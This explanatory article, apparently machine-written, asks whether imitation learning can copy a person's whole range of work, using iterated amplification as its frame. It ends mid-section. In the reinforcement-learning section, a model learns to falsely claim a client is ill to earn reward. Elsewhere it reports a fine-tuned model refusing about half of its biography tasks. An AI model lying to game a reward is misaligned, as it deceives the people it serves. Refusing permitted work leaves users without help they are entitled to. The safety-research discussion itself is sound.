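# Can imitation learning reproduce a person's full range of tasks?

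## What the assumption says and what imitation learning is

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a model learns to copy a person's behavior from records of what that person did. The person is called the *demonstrator*, though a program can also fill the role. Engineers use imitation learning to train robots, self-driving cars and language models. Some proposals for building safe AI also depend on it, because they start from a model that has copied a person well enough to do everything the person does at work.

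The best known of these proposals is AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's iterated amplification. Ajeya Cotra explained it in 2018 using the example of a personal assistant. A person, H, trains a first model, A[0], by a technique such as imitation learning. Cotra assumes that A[0] has nearly human-level capabilities and does all of a personal assistant's tasks as H would, including understanding instructions in English, writing emails and putting together a meeting schedule. She acknowledged that this called for something "much more powerful" than the imitation learning that "current systems are actually capable of".

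The scheme uses such a model because a copy of H stays within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers but does not remove the risk that the model does something nobody intended. The copy also runs much faster than H, and H can run many copies at once, giving one the client's lunch order and another the client's budget. Together, H and the copies then make better decisions than H alone and can serve as the demonstrator for the next model.

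The models of late 2026 are far more capable than any available to Cotra. But companies do not train them by imitation alone, so their capabilities don't settle whether her assumption holds.

### Behaviour cloning on one email

Behaviour cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrations as the training data.

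Suppose a client emails H asking to move Tuesday's call to later in the week. Recording software on H's computer stores each action H takes, paired with the situation in which H took it (the open email, the calendar, whatever else is on the screen). Opening Thursday in the calendar gives one pair, and dragging the call to three o'clock gives another. When H types a reply, each word can count as a further action. The whole series, from the client's email to the sent answer, is a *trajectory*. A few months of work yield many trajectories, which the training program splits into single pairs and shuffles. Santana points out that this treats the pairs as independent and so ignores the links between one action and the next.

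Training produces a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. During training, the model receives one of the recorded situations without H's action. It might put 50% on moving the call to Thursday, 30% on asking the client which day is best and 20% on offering two slots. The program then looks up what H did and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that action more probable. It repeats this many times over small random batches of pairs. The procedure treats H's action as correct by definition, without checking whether it was a good idea.

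In use, the model receives the current situation and picks an action according to its probabilities. The computer carries out the action, and the new screen becomes the next input. From the second step on, the model's earlier actions help create the situations it faces, so small errors can build on one another.

### The objective

Write $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ for the probability that H takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the model's probability, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Given $M$ recorded pairs, behaviour cloning looks for the parameters that maximise the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

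$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The logarithm is there for convenience. The probability of all the records together is a product of $M$ small numbers, and taking logs turns the product into a sum without changing where the maximum occurs.

There is another way to describe the same goal. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how badly a distribution $Q$ approximates a distribution $P$:

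$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree, and it grows when $Q$ gives little probability to things that $P$ makes likely. Put H in the place of $P$ and the model in the place of $Q$, average over the situations H meets, and split the logarithm of the fraction:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_H(a \mid s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

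The first term on the right depends only on H, so training can't change it. Behaviour cloning maximises the second term, using the records to estimate the true average. Maximising the log-probability is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence. Osa and Ota (2026) use this equivalence as their starting definition for robots in *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies*.

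Santana works through the divergence using a weather example, and the same numbers can be applied to the client's email. Suppose H responds to requests like this one by moving the call 70% of the time, asking the client 20% of the time and offering two slots 10% of the time.

| | Moves the call | Asks the client | Offers two slots | Average log-probability | KL divergence from H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
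| H | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.802 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.887 | 0.085 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.986 | 0.184 |

The best average score any model could get is −0.802, and a model's divergence is how far its average score falls below that. Even a perfect copy of H can't predict every choice, because H doesn't always choose the same way.

Two features of this objective matter for copying a whole person. First, H's records contain choices but no percentages. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts this with knowledge distillation, where one network trains on another network's full set of probabilities. A person can't supply those, so the model has to work out the 70, 20 and 10 from many similar requests. Second, the objective averages over the situations in the records, weighting each by how often it came up. If H rebuilds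 a trip after a cancelled flight once a year, that task barely affects the score, and a model can score very well while being hopeless at rebuilding trips.

### How reinforcement learning differs

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and a reward function scores them. Training raises the expected total reward, and the formula for that total does not include what H would have done.

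Suppose a model handling the client's call from the earlier example gets a reward of 1 whenever the call ends up in a new slot that everyone has accepted. The model might find a quicker way of proposing times than H ever used. It might also find that people give way at once if the email falsely says the client is ill. Training would strengthen both methods because both earn the reward. Behaviour cloning would give the lie a low probability unless H habitually told it, and would be just as unlikely to find the quicker method. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis likewise say that imitation in general aims to replicate the expert, and that methods that try to do better add something else to it.

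Reinforcement learning can take thousands or millions of steps of trial and error. Imitation learning learns directly from examples, but somebody has to produce them.

In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) considered what this means for safety. He worried less that scaling up imitation would make it dangerous than that it might "simply stop working", after which engineers would replace it or add to it. Ten years later, it is fair to say that AI companies have added to it.

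### Predicting text is imitation

Christiano also argued that imitation was already the dominant way to train AI systems, though it went by other names. Translation systems learn to copy human translators, and voice transcription systems learn to copy human transcribers. Language models are now the largest example of training by imitation.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show exactly how next-token prediction corresponds to behaviour cloning. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the "world" responds by adding that token to the end of the text. Under these definitions, the two methods have the same objective. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes this objective as the average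 log-probability a policy gives to each token after the ones before it. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the purpose as getting a model to output human-like text, and traces the method back to Markov and Shannon.

So a *base model*, a language model with no training beyond text prediction, is a behaviour clone of the millions of people who wrote its training text, though it copies no one of them in particular. Most of that text is finished work. An email in the training data doesn't include the drafts its writer deleted or the calendar the writer checked first, so the model is trained on a very broad range of what people write but on little of how they produced it.

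Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, trains the model in the same way on example answers. It is still behaviour cloning, but the demonstrator may be another model rather than a person. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes example conversations that Anthropic's Claude models wrote and then rewrote for training other versions of Claude.

After imitation, developers also train assistants with rewards. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning alongside prose and code, and Anthropic (2026) says Claude Sonnet 5.5 underwent "substantial post-training" after pretraining on large datasets. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude's alignment training includes documents about how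 Claude should behave, demonstrations, and a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. When an assistant trained this way manages somebody's calendar well, its success is not evidence for Cotra's assumption until someone has separated out what imitation contributed.

### Four meanings of "near-human"

Cotra's phrase "nearly human-level" can mean several things, and a model can meet one meaning while missing another.

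*Task success* means that the model gets the job done as often and as well as the person does. If the job is to move a call, the call is moved and everyone turns up. *Indistinguishability* means that a judge could not tell the model's behaviour from a human's. Some imitation methods build this test into training. For example, generative adversarial imitation learning, which Santana also covers, trains a second network to tell the learner's actions from the expert's, and trains the learner to produce actions that this network can't tell apart from the expert's. *Fidelity to a person* is stricter, because the model has to do what H would have done, which may differ from what another competent assistant would have done. *Range* means that the match, by whichever of these measures, holds over all of H's tasks, including the long ones and the ones H picked up over time.

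Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis see the split between success and fidelity throughout their field. Some applications need the expert's precise path, while for others any path to a similar result is enough.

In mathematics, a model can pass on success and fail on fidelity. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from many specialities. Few if any mathematicians could solve most of those problems alone. A faithful copy of one of them would fail where the mathematician fails, so a model that scores 98% is not such a copy. The reverse can happen in an office, where a model might reproduce H's greetings, jokes and typing errors so well that the client never suspects anything, and still book two calls for the same hour.

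A single success rate can hide large differences between tasks. Osa and Ota tested imitation-trained policies on a two-armed robot. With ordinary execution, the robot handed over a box and stacked cases in every trial, but stored a pen in only 30%. They then changed the software that turns the policy's predictions into motor commands, and the pen figure rose to 83%. The policy itself was unchanged, so the improvement did not come from imitating the demonstrator more closely. Osa and Ota suspect that slow movements had been spoiling the grip.

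Fidelity does buy success, up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues give the inequality. Let $r$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a completed piece of work. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{H}[r] - D$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, here taken over whole runs of behaviour from start to finish. If the model's complete runs are distributed almost as H's are, its average score on any task can fall only slightly below H's. Nothing follows in the other direction, as the mathematics case shows.

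Cotra's A[0] has to meet more than one of these standards at once. It must be good enough at the job for its copies to be worth having. It must also act as a human assistant would, because the hope that a team of copies stays safe depends on each copy doing so, and high scores can't substitute for that. This resemblance has to hold across everything H does.

### What the ideal case requires

For A[0] to come out of imitation as Cotra assumes, roughly five things have to be true.

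1. There must be enough recorded behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. Someone who typed 5,000 words every day for forty years would leave about 73 million words, or something like 100 million tokens, which is a hundred-thousandth as much. The hopeful reply is that a base model already has the general skills, so that H's records need to teach only what is peculiar to H. Even then, H's rare tasks will be rare in the records.

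2. The model must have access to what H knew. H picked Thursday afternoon because the client once mentioned on the phone that mornings are bad. If the software never recorded that phone call, the choice looks arbitrary, and the model can learn at best that H often picks afternoons. Santana's remedy for missing information is to feed the model more of the recent past, which works only for things that left a trace there. H's reasons can go missing in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an unethical shortcut. The rate of misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts in which the assistant more often reasoned openly about its values, it fell to about 3%. The demonstrator there was another model, but the lesson probably carries over to people: an action on its own fits many different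 rules.

3. The model must be able to do what H does. Behaviour cloning searches among the policies a given model can represent, and H's may not be among them. Rohatgi and colleagues call this *misspecification*, and their examples include a model too small for the variety of text on the internet and a weak student trained to copy a powerful teacher.

4. The match must survive long tasks. Arranging a conference takes hundreds of actions over several weeks, and each one starts from where the earlier ones left things. The standard illustration is the imitation-trained car that drifts slowly off the road.

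5. The model must go on learning as H does. After three months in the job H knows which of the client's colleagues never answer email, and H's behaviour has changed to suit. Behaviour cloning yields a policy whose parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it can adapt only through what turns up in its input. Current assistants already have the feature of A[0] that made copying attractive, and they can lack this one: Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, write that Claude can run as multiple instances at the same time and "can lack persistent memory". A hundred copies of H as H was on the day the recording stopped would be a strange team to put in charge of next year's calendar.

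## What the mathematics says about accumulating errors

Suppose that, on days left out of training, a model picks the same action as H 99.5% of the time. H takes about 200 actions in a working day, so this rate implies one mistake a day, but the model can make far more when it works on its own. The 99.5% was measured in situations from H's days, whereas the model will face situations that result from its own earlier actions.

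Suppose the model books the client's call at the same time as another meeting. H never double-books, so the records contain no example of H fixing a double booking. When a colleague asks which meeting is going ahead, the model has no similar case to copy. It is more likely to make another mistake here than on an ordinary email, and that mistake would put it in a situation even less like any H faced.

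### How one slip can cost a whole day

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the model's total loss can exceed H's by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length. Below, $T$ is the number of actions in the day, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of H's situations in which the model acts differently from H. Each action has a loss between 0 and 1. For simplicity, we assume that H always does the same thing in the same situation.

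1. Until its first slip, the model has done exactly what H would have done, so it is in a situation H would also have reached. The chance that the first slip comes at action $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the model's error rate on H's situations at that point in the day.
2. After the slip, the records guarantee nothing. In the worst case every action from $t$ to the end of the day costs 1, which makes $T-t+1$ in all and never more than $T$.
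3. Adding up over the day, with $J$ for expected total cost, gives

$$J(\text{model}) - J(H) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

The last step works because $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$.

With an error rate of 0.005 and 200 actions, $\varepsilon T^2$ is 200. The day has only 200 actions, so the bound allows even a model that gets every action wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that on some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of $T$. Suppose a model always gets the first action of the day wrong but matches H in the other 199 situations on H's days. Its error rate on those days is exactly 0.5%. In use, it may never see a familiar situation again after that first mistake.

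Most models' errors are more spread out. If each of a day's 200 actions goes wrong independently with probability 0.5%, then $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%, of days are flawless. How the other days turn out depends on what happens after an error.

| When slips happen and what follows | Expected wrong actions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Slips come at random, and the next action is as reliable as ever | 1 |
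| Slips come at random, and the model stays wrong until a second slip cancels the first | 57 |
| Slips come at random, and every later action that day is wrong | 74 |
| The slip always comes first, and every later action is wrong | 200 |

The 57 comes from a formula for a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Ross and colleagues take the formula from Kääriäinen. All four models would get the same score in a test on H's records.

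### Asking H about the model's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. H works as usual, and training produces a first model from the records.
2. The model does the job for a while, slips included.
3. H goes through the situations the model got into and notes what H would have done in each.
4. These answers join all the earlier data, and training produces a new model from the whole collection.
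5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

The second model has an example of H getting out of a double booking, although H never made one.

Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the day's cost if H takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the model handles the first $k$ actions of the day and H handles the rest, so that $k=0$ is H's day and $k=T$ is the model's. Each increase in $k$ hands one more action to the model. That action differs from H's with some probability, and when it does, it adds at most $u$. Over $T$ such steps, the model's day costs at most $uT\varepsilon$ more than H's, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the model itself gets into.

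If H can correct any mistake with one action, $u$ is 1 and the bound for the 200-action day is one error. If a double booking takes ten emails to sort out, $u$ is 10 and the bound is 10 errors. If the model sends one client's confidential budget to another, nobody can undo it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings the bound back to 200.

DAgger's guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and some policy available to the learner must do well on all the data collected so far. The proof also relies on strong convexity, which the linear models in Ross and colleagues' experiments have and neural networks generally lack. In practice the method often works with much less. In a racing game with a human demonstrator, extra laps of ordinary demonstration did not reduce falls from the track because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after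 15 rounds. Collecting labels in the learner's own situations can help even without more data. In the robot study *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), success rose from 66.7% to 87.8% when the same number of labels came from such situations.

For a personal assistant, 200 rounds of 200 answers would take about 111 hours of H's time, at ten seconds per answer. The answers are also a different kind of evidence from records, because H has to say what H would do in a bad situation that H's own actions would never have led to, and people are not always right about that.

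### When length stops mattering

For years the quadratic bound was the usual reason to distrust plain behaviour cloning on long tasks. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) then showed that, under certain conditions, the error has a bound that does not depend on the length of the task.

The model that botches every first action shows how this is possible. Every recorded day contradicts it, so training would reject it almost at once. A simplified version of the argument makes this exact. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite list $\Pi$ of policies, one of which is H's, and H always acts the same way in the same situation. Take a candidate that departs from H somewhere on a share $p$ of days. The chance that it fits all $n$ recorded days is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. So the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. To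 push that below a small number $\delta$, it is enough that

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The probability $p$ of departing from H at some point in the day is the same when the model is in charge, because the model's day and H's are identical up to the first departure. If $R$ is the most that a day's work can be worth, the model falls short of H by at most about $Rp$, with no factor of $T$. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form, $8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, for cloning with the log-probability objective.

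With a million candidates, a $\delta$ of 5% and 250 recorded days, $p$ is about 6.7%, so the model would depart from H at least once on roughly one day in fifteen. If it slipped independently with a probability of 0.5% per action, it would depart from H at least once on 63% of days. A model that still slips at that rate after a year of records therefore either had too few records for the number of policies it could have learned or did not meet one of the theorem's conditions.

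Those conditions are demanding. H's policy has to be on the list. The same parameters must be used at every step of the task, as they are in language models, because otherwise the list grows with $T$. The total value at stake must also not grow with $T$. That holds if all that matters is whether the conference takes place. If each of the 200 actions counts separately, the loss grows in proportion to $T$, and Foster and colleagues construct a task on which no method, including DAgger, can do better.

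The analysis also covers demonstrators whose choices vary, as H's do when H moves some calls and asks about others. Halving the loss then takes about four times as many days, compared with twice as many for a perfectly consistent H. If every action counts, the number of days needed can again grow with $T^2$, unless single actions make little difference to what follows.

A million candidates is also tiny compared with the number of possible settings of a modern network. Counting them all makes the bound useless for any number of days a person could work. Networks usually learn from far less data than such counts suggest, and a base model already favours sensible office behaviour, but neither fact provides a guarantee. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the demonstrators were neural networks and each imitator had the same architecture, so the first condition held by design. The loss did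 not grow with length in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task about closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complicated demonstrator.

Office work probably resembles the brackets more than the walking, since the work of arranging a conference changes from day to day over three weeks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) argues that when agents that work by typing commands are trained on longer histories, they have to learn a more complex policy, which takes more demonstrations. Under some conditions, its bounds favour training on stretches of medium length.

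### Why engineers still ask the demonstrator

Querying the demonstrator often helps in practice, which is odd if plain cloning can be this good. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations.

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a person who makes random slips, where the goal is to do as well as that person would without them. If a share $\eta$ of H's actions are slips, the paper's bound on the number of recorded days needed rises by a factor of $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of actions in a day. For a 200-action day, the factor is about 2.8 when H slips 0.5% of the time, 59 at 2%, and 32,000 at 5%. The paper proves that, in the worst case, the number of days needed grows exponentially with $T$ for any method that uses only records, even if the learner has an exact description of the noise. The growth becomes polynomial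 if the learner can ask H what to do in the situations the model itself reaches.

In one experiment by Sriraman and colleagues, small language models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by imitating an expert that had a 20% chance of going wrong at each step. Models trained by plain cloning learned nothing from more than a million expert interactions, and standard querying methods also failed. Only the researchers' own variant, in which the model always takes its most probable action while the expert comments, achieved perfect accuracy.

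How much error accumulation matters for Cotra's assumption depends on the standard A[0] must meet. The assumption requires A[0] to do the tasks as H would, and H occasionally emails the wrong person. A copy that makes the same mistake equally often is still faithful to H. The exponential penalty applies only if A[0] is expected to avoid H's mistakes.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find a different benefit of interaction. Plain cloning needs a model that can represent H's policy, down to the choice between "Best wishes" and "Kind regards". If the learner can query H along its own runs, the model only needs to represent H's *value function*, which is how well each action turns out on average if H carries on from there. The value function can be much simpler than the policy, because many different actions are equally good. Viano and colleagues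 also prove that representing the value function is not enough when the learner has only records of H.

The method guarantees a score close to H's, but not behaviour close to H's. That tradeoff suits a company selling an assistant, whereas iterated amplification uses imitation partly to keep behaviour close to H's.

### Actions on a continuous scale

All the favorable results so far assume that the model can match H's action exactly, as it can when the action is a word or a calendar slot. When the action is a steering angle, the model will always be off by some fraction of a degree, so it makes a small error at every step.

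*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where small disturbances die away by themselves, and even when the demonstrator's behaviour is smooth and perfectly consistent. The proof uses two possible systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each has a demonstrator whose corrections suit that system but would destabilise the other. A learner that imitates closely has to make corrections, and in one of the two systems they amplify its errors, although doing nothing would be safe in both. In a simulation built to be hard in this way, even random commands eventually did better than every trained policy.

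The theorem covers policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state and have at most simple randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error can stay under control if the demonstrations are varied enough, and that richer policies can avoid the particular failure used in their proof. One option is *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which error doubles at every step for a policy that uses only the current state. With chunks of eight actions, the paper's bound on the error still grows exponentially, but by only about 32% per step. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

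This is mainly a problem for robots, and later robot experiments test it. An assistant's actions are nearly all discrete. Even dragging a call across a calendar, which is continuous in principle, has a discrete result because the calendar snaps the call to the nearest slot.

### When H knows something the model cannot see

Missing information causes a different kind of error, which has little to do with the length of the task. Suppose every client has made an unrecorded phone call like the one about mornings, half to say that mornings are bad and half to say that afternoons are. H gets every client's preference right.

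Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove what perfect imitation then produces. If $s$ is everything H knows and $o$ is the part the model sees, the best possible clone follows

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big]$$

This is H's behaviour averaged over everything that might have been said on the phone. For a client with no other clues in the records, the clone offers mornings half the time and afternoons the other half. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the clone's behaviour and H's the *imitation gap*. Ten more years of records would only bring the estimate closer to 50%. Someone who read the emails without hearing the calls might see nothing wrong, but half the clients would be annoyed.

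A sensible newcomer would ask the client. H never asked, because H already knew, so the records contain no example of asking. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with the same structure. One of three doors hides a reward of 2, and the other two each hide a penalty of 2. A fourth door gives a reward of 1 to anyone who enters a code, which a player can learn by trial and error. The expert knows which door hides the reward of 2 and opens it. The clone picks one of the three doors at random, loses two thirds of a point on average, and never tries the code.

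Giving the model more of the history, as Santana suggests, can recover some of what H heard, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) develops this idea. But the added history can also mislead the model. An afternoon proposal earlier in the thread is good evidence in H's records that H knew the client's preference, but when the model is in use, it may have written that proposal itself as a guess. If it just continues the pattern, it will treat its own guess as H's knowledge.

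Another remedy is to change what the demonstrator knows. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, hid part of the task from human demonstrators, who then had to explore. Clones of these demonstrators did better on new mazes and on a robot task with new peg shapes. In an office, the equivalent would be for H to work for a month from the recorded information alone, so that the records would show H asking many questions. This would also slow H down and irritate colleagues. Weihs and colleagues instead use imitation only where the learner could in principle reproduce the expert, and train with rewards everywhere else. This may well work better, but it doesn't rely on imitation alone.

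### Copying a side effect

A model can also have all the information it needs and rely on the wrong part of it. Suppose H flags an email on a phone before moving the call on a laptop, and the software records only the laptop. In the records, a flag always appears just before a call is moved, so the model may learn to move a call whenever an email is flagged. It would then score perfectly on the records of H's work. But when the model is in use, nobody sets the flag, so it doesn't move the call.

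*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem for the field. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known cases. Driving policies with access to the car's speed learned that a stopped car stays stopped. Policies with access to past observations learned to repeat their previous action, which is called the "copycat" problem. An assistant could learn the same habit from H, who archives newsletters thirty at a time in the morning. After one "archive", the best guess is another "archive", but that guess is wrong when the next email is from the client.

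*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) notes that such models do well on recorded data and badly once they act for themselves. Testing them on held-out records therefore won't reveal the fault. The fault also complicates the advice about context, because a longer history may give the model what it needs to infer the phone call, but it also gives it more of its own past actions to repeat.

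The 2019 paper's remedy, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises it, is to train policies for many guesses about which inputs matter, then intervene in the environment to find the right guess. The evidence for this remedy came from simplified settings. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* concludes that every known case has needed its own fix, and that the general remedy, querying the demonstrator as DAgger does, is resource-intensive. Some researchers reject the causal account and attribute these failures to unfamiliar situations. The dispute changes little for someone building an assistant, because asking H about the situations the model encounters addresses both possible causes.

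### From theorems to an actual assistant

These formulas can't predict a particular assistant's failure rate. The upper bounds hold even for the worst task that fits the assumptions, and the negative results show only that errors accumulate badly on some task. Errors may do much less damage in an ordinary office, where colleagues notice double bookings and clients correct wrong dates.

The theorems also assume that the records are independent samples of one fixed way of working. H's days are not independent, because work on one conference spans many of them, and H works differently in December than in March. If the unit of work is a three-week project, a year supplies about 17 examples instead of the 250 in the earlier calculation. With the same million candidates, the bound on $p$ rises from 6.7% to about 99%, which guarantees almost nothing.

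The mathematics is more useful for distinguishing kinds of failure. Mistakes that become rarer as the records grow suggest a shortage of data, while those that persist suggest missing information, a misleading side effect, or a model that cannot represent what H does. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in the last case, the quality of text from ordinary next-token training can again get worse with length.

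The theorems also show that $u$ is worth measuring. A developer could estimate it by letting the assistant work until it makes a mistake, handing the unfinished job to H, and counting the actions H needs to put it right. Accuracy scores on H's records don't measure $u$. Where $u$ is large, it may be better for the assistant to stop before it acts. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators that can do this, and a theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda covers one that asks the demonstrator for help.

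## What happens when the imitator cannot do what the person does

The most favourable results about behaviour cloning assume that the model could learn H's policy. Sometimes it can't, because it lacks one of H's skills. Training still returns the available policy that scores closest to H, and Paul Christiano has argued that this policy can be useless.

### The copycat

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the Arbital website, Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears, mainly because it is safe. A copycat won't devise an elaborate plan to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

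Christiano thinks several objections to imitation have answers. It may be unclear what it means for a person to be "in the AI's situation", so he imagines the person operating the AI by remote control. If the person knows more than the AI's sensors report, the AI predicts from the sensor readings alone what the person would do. As the phone calls about mornings showed, that prediction may be no better than chance. People are also bad at some jobs, such as steering a robot arm by hand. For these, Christiano would have a person work with an AI that handles the basic motions, then train the next AI to copy the pair. Predicting a person may also seem a roundabout way to solve that person's problems, but Christiano replies that the predictor can use ordinary problem-solving methods. For instance, it can run a planning algorithm to predict someone's plan.

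The objection he considers serious is that people and machines have different abilities. A machine that far exceeds people in many respects may be unable to match them in others, so it probably can't copy a person exactly in any rich domain. Its behavior then depends on how it approximates what it can't copy.

### Stacking blocks

In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and drops them the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also drop them in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failure.

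The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no outcomes. If the robot always drops the blocks, its distance from the person is $\tfrac12(0.95 + 0.95) = 0.95$. If it always stacks slowly, the distance is 1, because the person never does that. The KL divergence from robot to person is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3.0, for always dropping. It is infinite for any policy that sometimes stacks slowly.

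| Robot's policy | Chance of doing what the person does on a given trial | Total variation distance | KL divergence, robot to person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drops the blocks | 5% | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| Drops them 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | 0.95 | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 1 | infinite |

The robot that always fails is the closest match on every measure, though it ties with the robot in the middle row on total variation. The robot in the middle row is nearly as useful as the person.

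Behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from person to robot. This divergence is infinite for all three policies because none of them ever stacks quickly. An engineer might respond by leaving out the recordings that the robot can't reproduce, but if speed counts as part of the demonstration, this removes every successful stack and leaves only drops in the training set. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) takes a similar approach for robots with different bodies, giving more weight to demonstrations that the learner could carry out.

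The engineer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. The game with the four doors had the same structure, and *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) traces such failures to exploration that the expert never demonstrates. Christiano's robot differs from the imitator in those cases because it lacks a skill rather than knowledge.

### The same problem in an inbox

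Suppose clients often ask H how much is left in their travel budget. In 95% of cases, H works it out from a spreadsheet and replies with the figure. In the other 5%, H writes "I'll get back to you" and forgets. The assistant can't do the calculation, and twenty figures look equally likely to it. It could forward the question to the accountant and reply the next day, but H has never needed to do that.

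The direction of the divergence now determines which bad policy scores best, and asking the accountant is never the best policy in either direction. Under behaviour cloning's objective, the best policy gives a figure 95% of the time, picked at random from the twenty. Its divergence is $0.95 \ln 20$, or about 2.8, and it sends a wrong figure to about 90% of the clients who ask. In the other direction, from model to person, the best policy promises an answer every time and never sends one, with a divergence of 3.0.

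Each policy also weakens the safety argument. The guessing assistant does things H wouldn't do, since H would never send an invented figure. The forgetful assistant only does things H has done, but it regularly repeats a lapse that H makes only occasionally.

Language models are known to guess when they don't know a fact. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found that a small base model could consistently recall 79% of the facts in about 3,500 example answers written by volunteers. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, the model wrote short biographies in which only 36% of the checked claims were correct. The researchers then removed the facts the base model couldn't consistently recall, and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it was left. After fine-tuning on the edited answers, 56% of the model's checked claims were correct, but it declined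 to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and gave about half as many correct facts in total.

Like stacking slowly or asking the accountant, refusing is something the model can do in place of a task it cannot. The model learned to refuse more often because the researchers had written refusals into the demonstrations. Another study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), linked learning unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning to mistakes about facts the model already knew, so training a model to imitate what it cannot do may also harm what it can.

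### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own remedy, proposed in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also changes the demonstrations by having the person do the task in a way that is easy to copy. Hugh, the human, demonstrates the task; Arthur, an AI system, learns it; and Eva, another AI system, tries to tell Arthur's work from Hugh's.

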